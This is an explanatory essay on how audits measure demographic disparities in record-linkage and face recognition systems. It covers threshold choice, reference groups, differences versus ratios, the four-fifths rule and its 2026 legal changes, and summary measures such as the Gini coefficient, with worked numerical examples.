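To compare missed matches at 1 false match per 10,000 pairs, a researcher would take the white figure at threshold 80 and the group B figure at threshold 90. Both are 4%, so there seems to be no disparity. But a system that uses 80 for everyone makes ten times as many false matches per pair in group B as among white people, and it misses true matches half as often. Comparing the groups at equal false match rates hides the first difference and wrongly suggests that the system misses true matches equally often in both groups.

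Grother and colleagues cite tests of four face recognition algorithms on police photographs, which found more false matches and fewer missed matches for African Americans than for white people.

Comparing groups at equal false match rates shows only whether the system could serve both groups equally well if each had its own threshold. In the example it could, because group B's scores are shifted but no less informative. This is useful to a developer, but it doesn't describe what happens to people at the threshold actually in use.

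### Who sets the threshold's target

Operators often choose a threshold by setting a target for the false match rate and finding the score that meets it on a set of test pairs. The threshold therefore depends on who is in the test set. The example below uses a target of 1 false match per 10,000 pairs and the same two groups as before.

| Test pairs | Threshold | False matches per 10,000, white | False matches per 10,000, group B | Missed match rate, white | Missed match rate, group B |
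|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 80 | 1.0 | 10 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 90% white, 10% group B | 82.8 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Half white, half group B | 87.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.7% | 3.3% |

When the threshold is set using only pairs of white people, their false match rate equals the target by construction. That rate therefore doesn't measure how well the system works for white people, and comparing another group with the target is the same as comparing it with white people. With a mixed test set, the false match rate is below the target for white people and above it for group B. Increasing group B's share of the test set reduces that group's false matches but increases missed matches for everyone, with a larger increase for white people.

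For some of their 2019 charts, Grother and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.00003 among white men in US police photographs, then applied it to immigration photographs. For many algorithms, the false match rate among men from Eastern Europe stayed close to this target, but for a few, notably those of the Chinese company SenseTime, it was far off. Setting a threshold on one kind of photograph therefore doesn't guarantee the same false match rate for the reference group on another.

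To count false matches, NIST now sets the threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003. Its table of missed matches uses a stricter threshold, which gives an overall false match rate of 0.00001. So no system with a single threshold would produce both of the rates NIST reports for an algorithm.

### When more attributes must agree

In the example above, group B's false match rate is ten times the white rate at every threshold, but real ratios can change a great deal as the threshold moves. Pollanen (2025) demonstrated this in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* with an imitation watchlist system. It checks each person against 15 attributes, such as being self-employed, married, foreign-born or aged 35 to 55, and flags anyone who matches at least a set number of them. Pollanen applied it to US census data on 30,162 people and treated all of them as innocent,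 so every flag is a false alert, and the rates are per person rather than per pair.

Pollanen defines a group's exposure as the average number of attributes that its members match. Among the groups with at least 100 people, Asian and Pacific Islander men had the highest exposure (3.68) and Black women the lowest (1.49).

| Attributes required | Asian and Pacific Islander men flagged | Black women flagged | Ratio | Difference |
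|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 16.9% | 4.1 | 52.7 points |
| 4 | 51.3% | 5.9% | 8.7 | 45.4 points |
| 5 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 15.5 | 32.1 points |
| 6 | 19.5% | 0.6% | 30.3 | 18.9 points |
| 7 | 7.7% | 0.1% | 107.1 | 7.6 points |

As the rule gets stricter, the ratio rises from 4.1 to 107.1 while the difference falls from about 53 points to 8. An auditor who reports only the ratio would conclude that stricter rules make the disparity much worse, while one who reports only the difference would conclude that they greatly reduce it.

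If attributes match independently and each match is rare, the share of a group with exactly *m* matches is roughly *e*^(−λ) λ^*m* ÷ *m*!, where λ is the group's exposure. The ratio of the two groups' shares is then proportional to (3.68 ÷ 1.49)^*m*, so each additional required attribute multiplies it by about 2.5. In the census data, each one multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 on average.

The last ratio is very unstable, however. The percentages and group sizes imply that it compares 46 of 601 Asian and Pacific Islander men with 1 of 1,399 Black women. If the system had flagged one more Black woman, the ratio would have been about 54. When the rule requires eight attributes, it flags no Black women and the ratio is undefined.

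White men had the second-highest exposure, at 2.74. Pollanen's figures imply that the five-attribute rule flags about 18% of them. With white men as the reference group, Asian and Pacific Islander men are 16 percentage points worse off and Black women 16 points better off. This ranking reflects Pollanen's choice of attributes, which include large capital gains, a high income and a managerial job. A real watchlist would use other attributes and could easily reverse the ranking. The data also contain no real suspects, so they can't show how many a stricter rule would miss.

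### Curves and operating points

A small change of threshold can alter an audit's verdict, so an audit that reports only one threshold can miss unfairness. Shahbazi and colleagues tested a neural-network matcher on song records, grouped by genre. They called the matcher unfair to a genre if the share of that genre's true matches it found was more than 20 percentage points below its overall share. By that standard, it was fair to every genre at a threshold of 0.60 but unfair to seven at 0.65. The test set had only 109 pairs, about 27 of them true matches, so one or two songs could decide the result for a genre.

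One remedy is to summarise performance over all thresholds in a single number, usually the area under the curve that plots the share of true matches found against the false match rate. Moslemi and Milani show that this number can hide differences between groups. They tested a matcher on records of academic papers and compared papers by women with the rest. The areas were almost equal, at 93.33% and 93.94%, but the curves differed. The matcher did better on one group along some parts of the curve and better on the other group elsewhere, and these differences cancelled out.

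They propose adding up the gap at every threshold, ignoring its sign:

bias = ∫₀¹ |rate of one group at threshold θ − rate of the other group at θ| dθ

If two groups' missed match rates differ by 10 points between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 and are equal elsewhere, the bias is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel, but the measure doesn't show which group is worse off, and it gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use. It also depends on the scale of the scores. If the supplier stretches the scale so that scores from 0.4 to 0.6 run from 0.2 to 0.8, the bias triples to 6 points, although the system can still make the same decisions.

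Publishing the curves themselves is better. NIST has plotted them for gallery searches by race and sex, using at least 1,280 thresholds for each. A plot of missed matches against false matches needs a mark on each group's curve at the shared threshold. Otherwise readers will tend to compare the curves at equal false match rates, with the result described above. Plotting each error rate against the threshold avoids this, because any vertical line then shows all the groups at the same threshold.

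Curves show an operator how changing the threshold would affect each group, and they make it harder for a supplier to present only a flattering threshold. They don't show how many people the current system affects, so the auditor and anyone deciding whether the system meets a contract or legal standard also need the error counts at the threshold in use. The parties should agree on that threshold before they see the results by group. Otherwise, a supplier could choose between 0.60 and 0.65 based on which one makes the system pass.

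## Choosing the reference group

After measuring each group's error rate, an auditor needs something to compare the rates with. The four groups in the invented audit below differ greatly in size, as groups often do in real data.

| | White | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True matches | 8,000 | 1,500 | 480 | 20 |
| Missed | 320 | 90 | 12 | 0 |
| Missed match rate | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 0% |

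The next table gives each group's gap from several possible reference points, in percentage points.

| Reference point | White | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group, or a named advantaged group (white people in both cases) | 0 | +2.0 | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| Group with the lowest rate (D) | +4.0 | +6.0 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Average over all true matches (4.2%) | −0.2 | +1.8 | −1.7 | −4.2 |
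| Average of the four group rates (3.1%) | +0.9 | +2.9 | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| Everyone outside the group | −1.1 | +2.1 | −1.8 | −4.2 |
| Fixed target of 3% | +1.0 | +3.0 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

Group B is the worst off in every row. White people range from 4 points worse off than the reference to 1.1 points better off.

### What each reference point measures

Using the largest group as the reference shows whether smaller groups are served as well as the most common kind of user. Its error rate is also based on the most data, so chance affects it least. But the largest group may not be the best served, and which group is largest varies by place. If two hospitals used the same software and each group's error rate was the same at both, they could still report different gaps if one served mostly white patients and the other mostly Hispanic patients.

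An auditor can instead name a socially advantaged group as the reference before seeing the results. This tests whether the system adds to a disadvantage that other groups already face. The reference stays the same across sites and years, and nobody can change it afterwards to make the gaps look smaller. But a group with advantages in jobs or housing may have none in record linkage. For example, white women who change their surnames at marriage are hard to match.

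The group with the lowest error rate shows how well the system already works for some people, and so how much it might improve for everyone else. In the example, this is group D, which has only 20 true matches. If the system missed 4.2% of group D's matches in the long run, the same as the overall rate, it would still find all 20 about 42% of the time.

Equal group sizes don't remove this problem. Suppose that five groups have 200 true matches each and that the system misses 4% of them in every group in the long run. The lowest of the five measured rates will average about 2.5% and the other four about 4.4%, so an audit will typically show a gap of about 1.9 points where none exists. Other groups may also be unable to reach the lowest rate. If people in group C rarely move house or change their names, even much better software might not lower group B's rate to 2.5%.

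An average over everyone shows which groups do worse than the population as a whole, without making any one group the standard. But white people have 80% of the true matches in the example, so the average is within 0.2 points of their rate. The average also depends on each group's share of the true matches. If group B had 4,500 true matches, the average would rise to 4.6% and group B's gap would shrink from 1.8 points to 1.4, even if the system still missed 6% of its matches. Averaging the four group rates avoids both effects, but it gives the 20 matches in group D as much weight as the 8,000 among white people.

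Comparing each group with everyone outside it makes sense when one community complains about a system, because it shows whether members do worse than non-members. Unlike a comparison with the overall average, it doesn't compare a group partly with itself. But the reference rate differs for each group, so subtracting one group's gap from another's doesn't give the difference between their error rates. Two groups with high error rates also make each other's gaps smaller, because each raises the other's reference rate.

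A fixed target shows whether the system is good enough. The system can miss it for any group, including white people, and a supplier can't get closer to it by making the system worse for the reference group. But someone has to pick the number. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities Among US Children and Adolescents in Use of Dental Care* (Robison, Wei and Hsia, 2020) used both a target and a reference group. The target, from the US government's Healthy People 2020 programme, was for 49% of children to see a dentist each year.

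| | Saw a dentist in 2001 | Saw a dentist in 2016 | 2016 gap from target | 2016 gap from white children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56.8% | 59.8% | +10.8 points | 0 |
| Hispanic | 33.3% | 50.7% | +1.7 points | −9.1 points |
| Black | 31.4% | 44.1% | −4.9 points | −15.7 points |

By 2016, Hispanic children had reached the target but were still 9.1 points behind white children. A report that gave only one of these results would mislead. White children had already passed the target in 2001, so the target was low for the country as a whole. A reference group has a different drawback, because its own rate changes. Hispanic children's use of dentists rose by 17.4 points, but their gap from white children narrowed by about 3 points less than that, because white children's use rose too.

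Robison and her coauthors followed the Healthy People method for measuring disparities and chose white children as the reference group because they had the best rate. In their data, the advantaged group was also the best-off group, so an auditor using either as the reference would have made the same choice.

Finally, an auditor can compare every pair of groups instead of choosing a reference. This shows every gap between groups, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 6 with four groups to 28 with eight. A few of those 28 gaps will probably look large by chance, and not many readers will study them all. Summary measures, such as the Gini coefficient that NIST reports, reduce the comparisons to one number but don't show which group is worse off.

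### How white people became the default

Part of the explanation is technical. To model an outcome by group, a statistician usually gives each group an indicator variable, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Each person's indicators add up to 1, which makes them redundant in a model that already has a constant term. The statistician therefore has to leave out one group's indicator, and each remaining coefficient measures the difference between its group and the omitted one.

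This explains why there is a reference group but not why it is white. The statistical language R, for example, omits the first category in alphabetical order unless the user chooses another, and "White" usually comes last.

Sample size better explains why auditors use white people as the reference group. In the invented audit, the gap between group B and white people has a standard error (the typical size of the error from sampling) of about 0.7 points. With group D as the reference, the standard error would be about 4.4 points, assuming that group D's long-run rate is 4%. Errors in the reference rate also matter more than errors in any other rate, because they affect every gap in the audit. White people are the largest group in most American and British data, so a statistician who thinks only about precision will choose them.

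But sample size can't be the whole explanation either. Elliott, James and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-sectional Comparison of Disparities by Race Using White vs Hispanic as Reference*, point out that health researchers often use a white reference, without explaining why, even when white people are a minority of the sample. They suggest that implicit bias among scientists, who are mostly white, may contribute. They also note that medical research has a long history of excluding other groups, which helped make white people the majority in many samples.

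The remaining reason is about discrimination. Someone who wants to know whether Black patients get worse treatment because of racism will naturally compare them with the people who have benefited from racism. Auditors who make this argument choose white people explicitly as an advantaged group, regardless of the group's size.

Gracia, Cheirif and colleagues (2015), in *Harnessing Data to Assess Equity of Care by Race, Ethnicity and Language*, give unusually explicit reasons for their choice. They worked on an equity programme at Texas Health Resources, a large hospital system, and checked whether patients in 19,873 cases received all the recommended treatments for their condition. They considered the total population and the best-off group valid reference points too, but rejected the first because it would not account for population shifts over time, and the second because it would probably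 be small for some diagnoses and could skew the comparison.

They chose white patients as the reference group because this group was likely to have the most data, because they regarded it as the most advantaged, and because most of the hospitals' care teams were white. They don't explain why the care teams' race matters. Perhaps they thought staff might favour patients like themselves.

The programme's results allow a check on these reasons. The table shows the share of cases in which patients received all the recommended care.

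| Condition | White patients | All patients | Best-scoring groups (number of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 97.64% | 97.66% | 100%: Asian (48), Native American and Pacific Islander (8) |
| Heart failure | 97.71% | 97.79% | 100%: "Other" (58) |
| Pneumonia | 97.40% | 97.40% | 100%: Asian (55), Native American and Pacific Islander (11) |
| Surgery | 94.25% | 94.27% | 100%: Native American and Pacific Islander (24) |

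Using all patients instead of white patients as the reference group made almost no difference. White patients accounted for 72% to 82% of the cases, so the two groups' rates were never more than 0.1 points apart.

The concern about small groups was justified. Even if the underlying rate of inadequate heart attack care were 2.3% for every group, a group of 8 patients would have about an 83% chance of scoring 100%. Native American and Pacific Islander patients had the highest score for three conditions but the lowest for heart failure, where care fell short for one patient in ten. The group with the highest heart failure score was "Other", which makes little sense as a standard because it includes patients of unknown race.

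The statistical test did not detect the problem. For heart attacks, it gave a *p*-value below 0.0001 for both the group of 48 and the group of 8. The test uses a group's own results to estimate how much its score might vary, so a group with no failures appears to have no uncertainty, however small it is. Gracia and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these groups.

The claim that white patients were the most advantaged is less well supported. They did not have the highest score for any condition. For surgery, every group except Black patients scored higher than white patients, although most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

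### Objections to the default

One objection to using white people as the reference group is that it makes their outcomes the goal. In *Cardiovascular Outcomes, Health-Promoting Behaviors, and Social Determinants*, Schwartz, Kringle and colleagues (2024) used a 2019 telephone survey of 418,256 US adults to compare rates of heart disease and related conditions. High blood pressure affected 41% of Black adults, 34% of white adults and 20% of Asian adults. The gap for Black adults is therefore 7 points with white adults as the reference group and 21 points with Asian adults. Schwartz and colleagues argue that other groups should aim for the best possible health, rather than "the same mediocre cardiovascular health as White individuals".

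People who commission audits tend to treat a disparity of zero as success, even though a reference group is only a point to measure from and need not be a goal. A linkage system that missed 20% of true matches in every group would be terrible, but it would show no disparity relative to white people.

The blood pressure figures also show why another group's lower rate isn't automatically a fair goal. Schwartz and colleagues chose not to adjust for age, and only 10% of the Asian adults in their weighted sample were 65 or older, so some of the 21-point gap may be due to age. Similarly, a group may have few missed matches because its members are at an age when people seldom change their names, and a better algorithm would not give other groups that advantage.

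Another objection is that a single reference group hides the gaps between the other groups. An audit of eight groups that compares the other seven with white people reports 7 of the 28 possible gaps. A reader can work out the size of the other 21 from the published figures, but usually can't tell which of them might be due to chance.

Using white people as the reference group also treats them as if they were all alike. Elliott and colleagues cite research that found more variation in health among white people than between white people and other groups. Schwartz and colleagues note that the white category has included about 3.6 million Arab Americans. As noted earlier, their names may affect the white error rate in record linkage. A narrower label, such as NIST's Eastern European baseline, helps somewhat but still covers a broad group.

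For matching systems, the most important objection to using white people as the reference group is that they may not be the group the system serves best. In one of Lam and colleagues' tests, Asian voters had a much lower missed match rate than white voters. An auditor who expects white people to come out ahead may dismiss a negative gap like this one, even though it suggests the system could do better for white people too.

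Defenders of the white reference group have a good objection to using the group with the lowest rate instead. At Texas Health, that rule would have made white surgical patients look disadvantaged because they were 5.75 points behind a group of 24 Native American and Pacific Islander patients. The reference group would also have changed from one condition to the next only by chance. A fixed reference group prevents this, and choosing the historically advantaged group lets readers see whether a new system continues that advantage.

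This answer supports naming a reference group in advance, but supports using white people as that group only where they are the advantaged group. The auditor can still make other comparisons. Publishing every group's error rate, with the number of true matches used to calculate it, already meets most of the objections.

### The same referrals with two reference groups

Elliott and colleagues tested what happens when researchers change only the reference group. They studied 66,402 speech therapy referrals from 2017 to 2020 in a Southern California health system, all for patients under 27 with developmental disabilities. The outcome was whether the patient received any speech therapy within a year of the referral. Parents or caregivers had reported the patient's race and ethnicity.

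The researchers fitted one logistic regression, adjusting for age, sex, insurance, diagnosis, year and whether the patient had several referrals. They reported its results twice, first with white patients as the reference and then with Hispanic patients, the largest group. The table gives the odds ratios, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes 1, the value for no difference. An odds ratio of 0.72 would lower an 82% chance of receiving therapy to 77%.

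| Group | Share of referrals | White reference | Hispanic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 22.5% | 1 | 1.26* |
| Hispanic | 55.3% | 0.79* | 1 |
| Asian | 9.3% | 0.96 | 1.21* |
| Black | 7.2% | 0.72* | 0.91* |
| Other | 4.0% | 0.85* | 1.07 |
| Multiracial | 0.9% | 1.07 | 1.35* |
| Pacific Islander | 0.5% | 0.74* | 0.94 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.2% | 0.91 | 1.15 |

When white patients are the reference group, four groups do significantly worse and none does better, so the results look like a list of disadvantaged groups. When Hispanic patients are the reference group, three groups do significantly better and only Black patients do worse. Elliott and colleagues argue that the second comparison makes racial advantage visible.

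Both columns come from the same model. Apart from rounding, each figure in the last column is the one beside it divided by 0.79, the Hispanic odds ratio. The second version adds a confidence interval for each comparison with Hispanic patients. From the first version alone, a reader could calculate that Black patients had lower odds than Hispanic patients but couldn't tell whether the difference might be due to chance.

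Using Hispanic patients as the reference group also hides a disparity. Pacific Islander patients had clearly lower odds than white patients, but their odds were close to those of Hispanic patients, so the last column doesn't show their disadvantage. When the reference group is itself badly served, other badly served groups look normal. Replacing white patients with the largest group would therefore reveal some disparities but hide others. Elliott and colleagues recommend using at least two reference groups, chosen to suit the community.

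The adjustment mattered more than the reference group for the largest comparison in the study. Before adjustment, 82.0% of white patients' referrals and 81.7% of Hispanic patients' referrals led to therapy. The odds ratio of 0.79 appears only after the model accounts for insurance, diagnosis and the other factors. Elliott and colleagues caution that factors such as insurance may be part of how racism affects care, in which case adjusting for them needs a justification. The choice of adjustments probably deserves at least as much thought from an auditor as the choice of reference group.

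### How tools and rules choose

Aequitas, an open-source audit toolkit that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2018, divides each group's error rate by the rate of a reference group. The user can set the reference as the largest group, as the group with the lowest value for each measure, or as a group they name.

In the invented audit at the start of this section, the first method uses white people as the reference group and gives group B a ratio of 1.5. The second uses group D, whose rate is zero, so the ratio is undefined. The second method can also use different reference groups for missed matches and false matches, and a reader could overlook that the ratios then have different baselines. By default, Aequitas treats ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair.

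The figure of 0.8 comes from American employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. White people are therefore the reference group only when employers select them at the highest rate. Because selection is a good outcome for an applicant, the equivalent reference in an audit of error rates is the group with the lowest error rate.

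The choice of reference group can change the result of an audit. Suppose an employer selects 50% of Asian applicants, 39% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants. With white applicants as the reference group, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.92, and the employer passes the four-fifths rule. If the reference is instead the group with the highest rate, the ratios are 0.72 for Black applicants and 0.78 for white applicants, and the employer fails on both.

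New York City requires annual independent audits of automated hiring tools, and these also compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. The city sets no minimum ratio, but employers have to publish the ratios. Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which limits the problem of tiny reference groups. Applying this exclusion to the heart attack cases at Texas Health would remove both groups with perfect scores. Hispanic patients would become the reference, and the gap for Black patients would fall from 3.5 points to 2.0. An auditor could also bar small groups from serving as the reference while still reporting their gaps, which seems fairer to those groups.

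In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim warn developers against treating the four-fifths rule as a legal standard. The agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. Courts have generally declined to adopt it as the test for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, intentionally or not. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

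Raghavan and Kim also show that the rule ignores sample size. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio, 0.67, as a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated an adverse impact on men.

The result also depends on how selective the process is. If an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails. If it hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81 and it passes, even though the second process rejects far more Black applicants who would have been hired at the white rate.

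For the same reason, the rule is a poor test of a matching system. If a system misses 1% of true matches for white people and 20% for group B, it finds 99% and 80%. The ratio of these success rates is 0.81, so the system would pass even though it misses group B's matches 20 times as often as white people's.

### The four-fifths rule in 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department declared the Guidelines unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The department's lawyers argue that employers who fear liability for unequal results alone will make decisions based on race to avoid it. In their reading, Title VII covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and tests and other job requirements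 are presumed to be job-related.

The opinion also contends that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group. This is partly a result of the reference point. If an employer compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, all the others fall below it unless they tie. The four-fifths margin and tests of statistical significance are meant to screen out small gaps.

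In July 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to withdraw them altogether. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. As of early December 2026, the withdrawal does not appear to be final.

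Title VII has not changed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under the statute. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that such claims are one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable when automated hiring tools discriminate.

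Auditors need group labels whatever reference point they choose, so losing the data may matter more to them than losing the rule. In July 2026 the administration also moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report the make-up of their workforce each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60* (2026). Employers may still have to collect such data under some state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

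The Guidelines cover hiring and promotion, so most matching systems were never subject to them. The exceptions are systems that help select employees, for example by linking applicants to criminal records in a background check.

### The reference class problem

The "reference class problem" in the philosophy of probability is the question of which population a person's own probability should come from. Despite the similar name, it is different from the choice of a reference group. Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely its software is to miss a match for a 75-year-old South Asian woman. The missed match rate might be 4% among all patients, 7% among South Asian patients and 3% among patients over 70. She belongs to all three populations, and the data alone don't determine which figure is her risk. People in a narrower population resemble her more closely, but there are fewer of them,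 so their rate is less certain.

Once the auditor has settled on 7% as the rate for South Asian patients, they still have to decide whether to compare it with the rate for white patients, the average or a target. An auditor can get either decision wrong even if the other is right.

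## Expressing the gap and its uncertainty

An auditor who has an error rate for each group and a reference point can state the gap between them as a difference or as a ratio. For a group with error rate *e* and a reference rate *r*:

difference = *e* − *r*

ratio = *e* ÷ *r*

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), international standard 19795-10 for measuring how biometric systems perform across demographic groups, defines the gap both as a difference and as a ratio. If the missed match rate is 10% in one group and 20% in another, the gap is 10 percentage points or a factor of 2.

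### What a change of reference alters

Suppose the auditor replaces the reference rate *r* with another rate, *s*. The new gaps follow from the old ones:

*e* − *s* = (*e* − *r*) − (*s* − *r*)

*e* ÷ *s* = (*e* ÷ *r*) ÷ (*s* ÷ *r*)

The last bracket in each line is the same for every group, so changing the reference group subtracts one constant from every difference and divides every ratio by another. The table shows this for the three larger groups in the earlier invented audit.

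| | Missed match rate | Difference from white | Difference from C | Ratio to white | Ratio to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.0% | 0 | +1.5 points | 1 | 1.6 |
| Group B | 6.0% | +2.0 points | +3.5 points | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Group C | 2.5% | −1.5 points | 0 | 0.625 | 1 |

The constant is −1.5 points for the differences (subtracting it adds 1.5) and 0.625 for the ratios. The groups keep the same order and spacing.

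The choice of reference group can still change which groups fall outside Aequitas's default range of 0.8 to 1.25. With white people as the reference, groups B and C fall outside it, group C because the system misses so few of its matches. With group C as the reference, group B and white people fall outside it.

This matters more when software acts on the result. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tests methods that correct the predictions of early warning systems. Two of these methods use group size to decide which group to correct. For residency status, a different rule picked a different group, and one of the methods changed 706 predictions under the original rule but none under the new one.

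Statistical significance can also change with the reference group. Group B's gap of 2 points from white people is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Group B's gap of 6 points from group D, which has only 20 true matches, is less than one and a half times its standard error, so the evidence for this larger gap is much weaker.

### When a difference shrinks and a ratio grows

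Trends depend on the reference too, and on whether the auditor subtracts or divides. In this invented example, a system improves for everyone.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| White missed match rate | 4% | 2% |
| Group B missed match rate | 8% | 5% |
| Group C missed match rate | 6% | 2.5% |
| B minus white | 4 points | 3 points |
| B divided by white | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B minus C | 2 points | 2.5 points |
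| B divided by C | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Group B's rate fell by 3 points and the white rate by 2, so the difference between them narrowed. But the white rate halved while group B's fell by only three-eighths, so the ratio grew. The supplier could truthfully say that the gap shrank by a quarter, using the difference, and a critic could use the ratio to say that it grew by a quarter. The gap measured against group C grew by either method, because group C improved the most.

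The difference is more useful for counting the people affected. For every 1,000 true matches in group B, the system now misses 30 more than it would at the white rate, down from 40. The ratio is more useful when errors are rare. If one group's false match rate is 0.001% and another's is 0.05%, the difference is only 0.049 percentage points, but members of the second group face 50 times the risk in each comparison. As with Pollanen's watchlist, the ratio can rise sharply while the difference shrinks. Readers can calculate both if the auditor publishes the rates themselves.

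As the discussion of the four-fifths rule showed, the ratio of success rates can look acceptable when the ratio of error rates is terrible. One ratio can also improve while the other worsens. In the example, the ratio of group B's success rate to the white rate moves closer to 1, from 92 ÷ 96 = 0.958 to 95 ÷ 98 = 0.969, while the ratio of error rates gets worse over the same two years.

Differences don't have this problem, since a gap of 4 points in errors is a gap of −4 points in successes. The odds ratio, which Elliott and colleagues used for speech therapy referrals, avoids it too. The odds of an error are the error rate divided by the success rate, so switching from errors to successes just inverts the ratio. Here the odds ratio rises from 2.09 to 2.58, close to the ratio of error rates, as it always is when errors are rare. But few people have an intuition for odds.

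### Measures without a named reference group

When there are many groups, an auditor may want a single number for the whole system, perhaps to compare suppliers. The table shows five such measures for the invented audit in three cases: without group D, with group D, and with one missed match in group D instead of none.

| Measure | White, B and C | With D (0 of 20 missed) | With D (1 of 20 missed) |
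|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate − lowest rate | 3.5 points | 6.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Highest rate ÷ lowest rate | 2.4 | undefined | 2.4 |
| Highest rate ÷ arithmetic mean | 1.44 | 1.92 | 1.37 |
| Highest rate ÷ geometric mean | 1.53 | undefined | 1.44 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the *n* group rates divided by *n*. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of their product, here the cube root of 4 × 6 × 2.5, or 3.9%. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is

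Gini = average gap between two groups ÷ (2 × arithmetic mean)

where the average runs over every pair of groups and ignores signs. The three gaps are 2, 1.5 and 3.5 points, which average 2.33. Dividing by twice the mean of 4.17 gives 0.28. This version, from Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, includes a correction for small numbers of groups. It runs from 0, when all the rates are equal, to 1, when one group has all the errors.

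Comparing only the highest and lowest error rates leaves out every group in between, so a system that serves one group badly can get the same result as one that serves five groups badly.

The highest group's rate divided by the arithmetic mean can't exceed the number of groups, however widely the rates differ. Suppose three groups have 1, 10 and 100 false matches per million comparisons. The highest rate is 100 times the lowest but only 2.7 times the arithmetic mean of 37. The geometric mean is 10, so the highest rate is 10 times the geometric mean. The geometric mean treats a rate ten times higher and a rate ten times lower as equally far away, which suits false match rates that differ by orders of magnitude. NIST also reports how far the groups typically are from the geometric mean, by averaging the absolute base-10 logarithms of their ratios to it. Here the absolute logarithms are 1, 0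 and 1, which average 0.67, equivalent to a factor of about 4.6.

However, if one group has no errors, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio of the highest rate to it is undefined. The ratio can also be misleading when rates are close to zero. For example, if one system has missed match rates of 0.01% and 0.5% in two groups, and another has rates of 4% and 6%, the first is better for both groups. But its highest rate is 7 times the geometric mean, compared with 1.2 times for the second. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, a 2022 NIST draft discussed this problem but still made the ratio to the geometric mean its leading candidate.

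The Gini coefficient can be calculated when a group has no missed matches, but it can be very sensitive to such zeros. If group D, a group of 20, had one missed match instead of none, the coefficient would fall from 0.52 to 0.22. It also depends on how the auditor draws the groups. Howard and colleagues warn that someone could "cheat the system" by merging groups, and recommend reporting the grouping and the group sizes. If the auditor merged groups B and C into a single "non-white" group, that group's missed match rate would be 5.2%, and the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.28 to 0.13. Leaving out a reference group therefore doesn't remove the auditor's discretion over which groups to count.

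### Combining both kinds of error

Some measures go further and put false matches and missed matches into one score. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate:

FDR = 1 − [α × largest gap in false match rates + (1 − α) × largest gap in missed match rates]

A score of 1 means no gaps, and the weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much false matches count. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel used differences because a ratio fails when a group's rate is zero.

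In face recognition, the false match rate is usually far lower than the missed match rate, so a score that weights them equally barely reflects gaps in false matches. If the largest gaps are 0.05 percentage points for false matches and 5 for missed matches, equal weights give a score of 0.97475, and removing the false match gap would raise it only to 0.975. When Howard and colleagues calculated the measure for 126 algorithms with equal weights, over 95% of the scores were between 0.9 and 1. False matches typically contributed as much as missed matches only when α, the weight on false matches, reached about 0.99.

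NIST scientists proposed multiplying ratios instead, which solves the problem of scale, but the product has no upper limit and the method again fails when a rate is zero. Howard and colleagues proposed a weighted average of two Gini coefficients, one for each kind of error. Any such score can hide that the two kinds of error fall on different groups, so it can't replace the separate rates.

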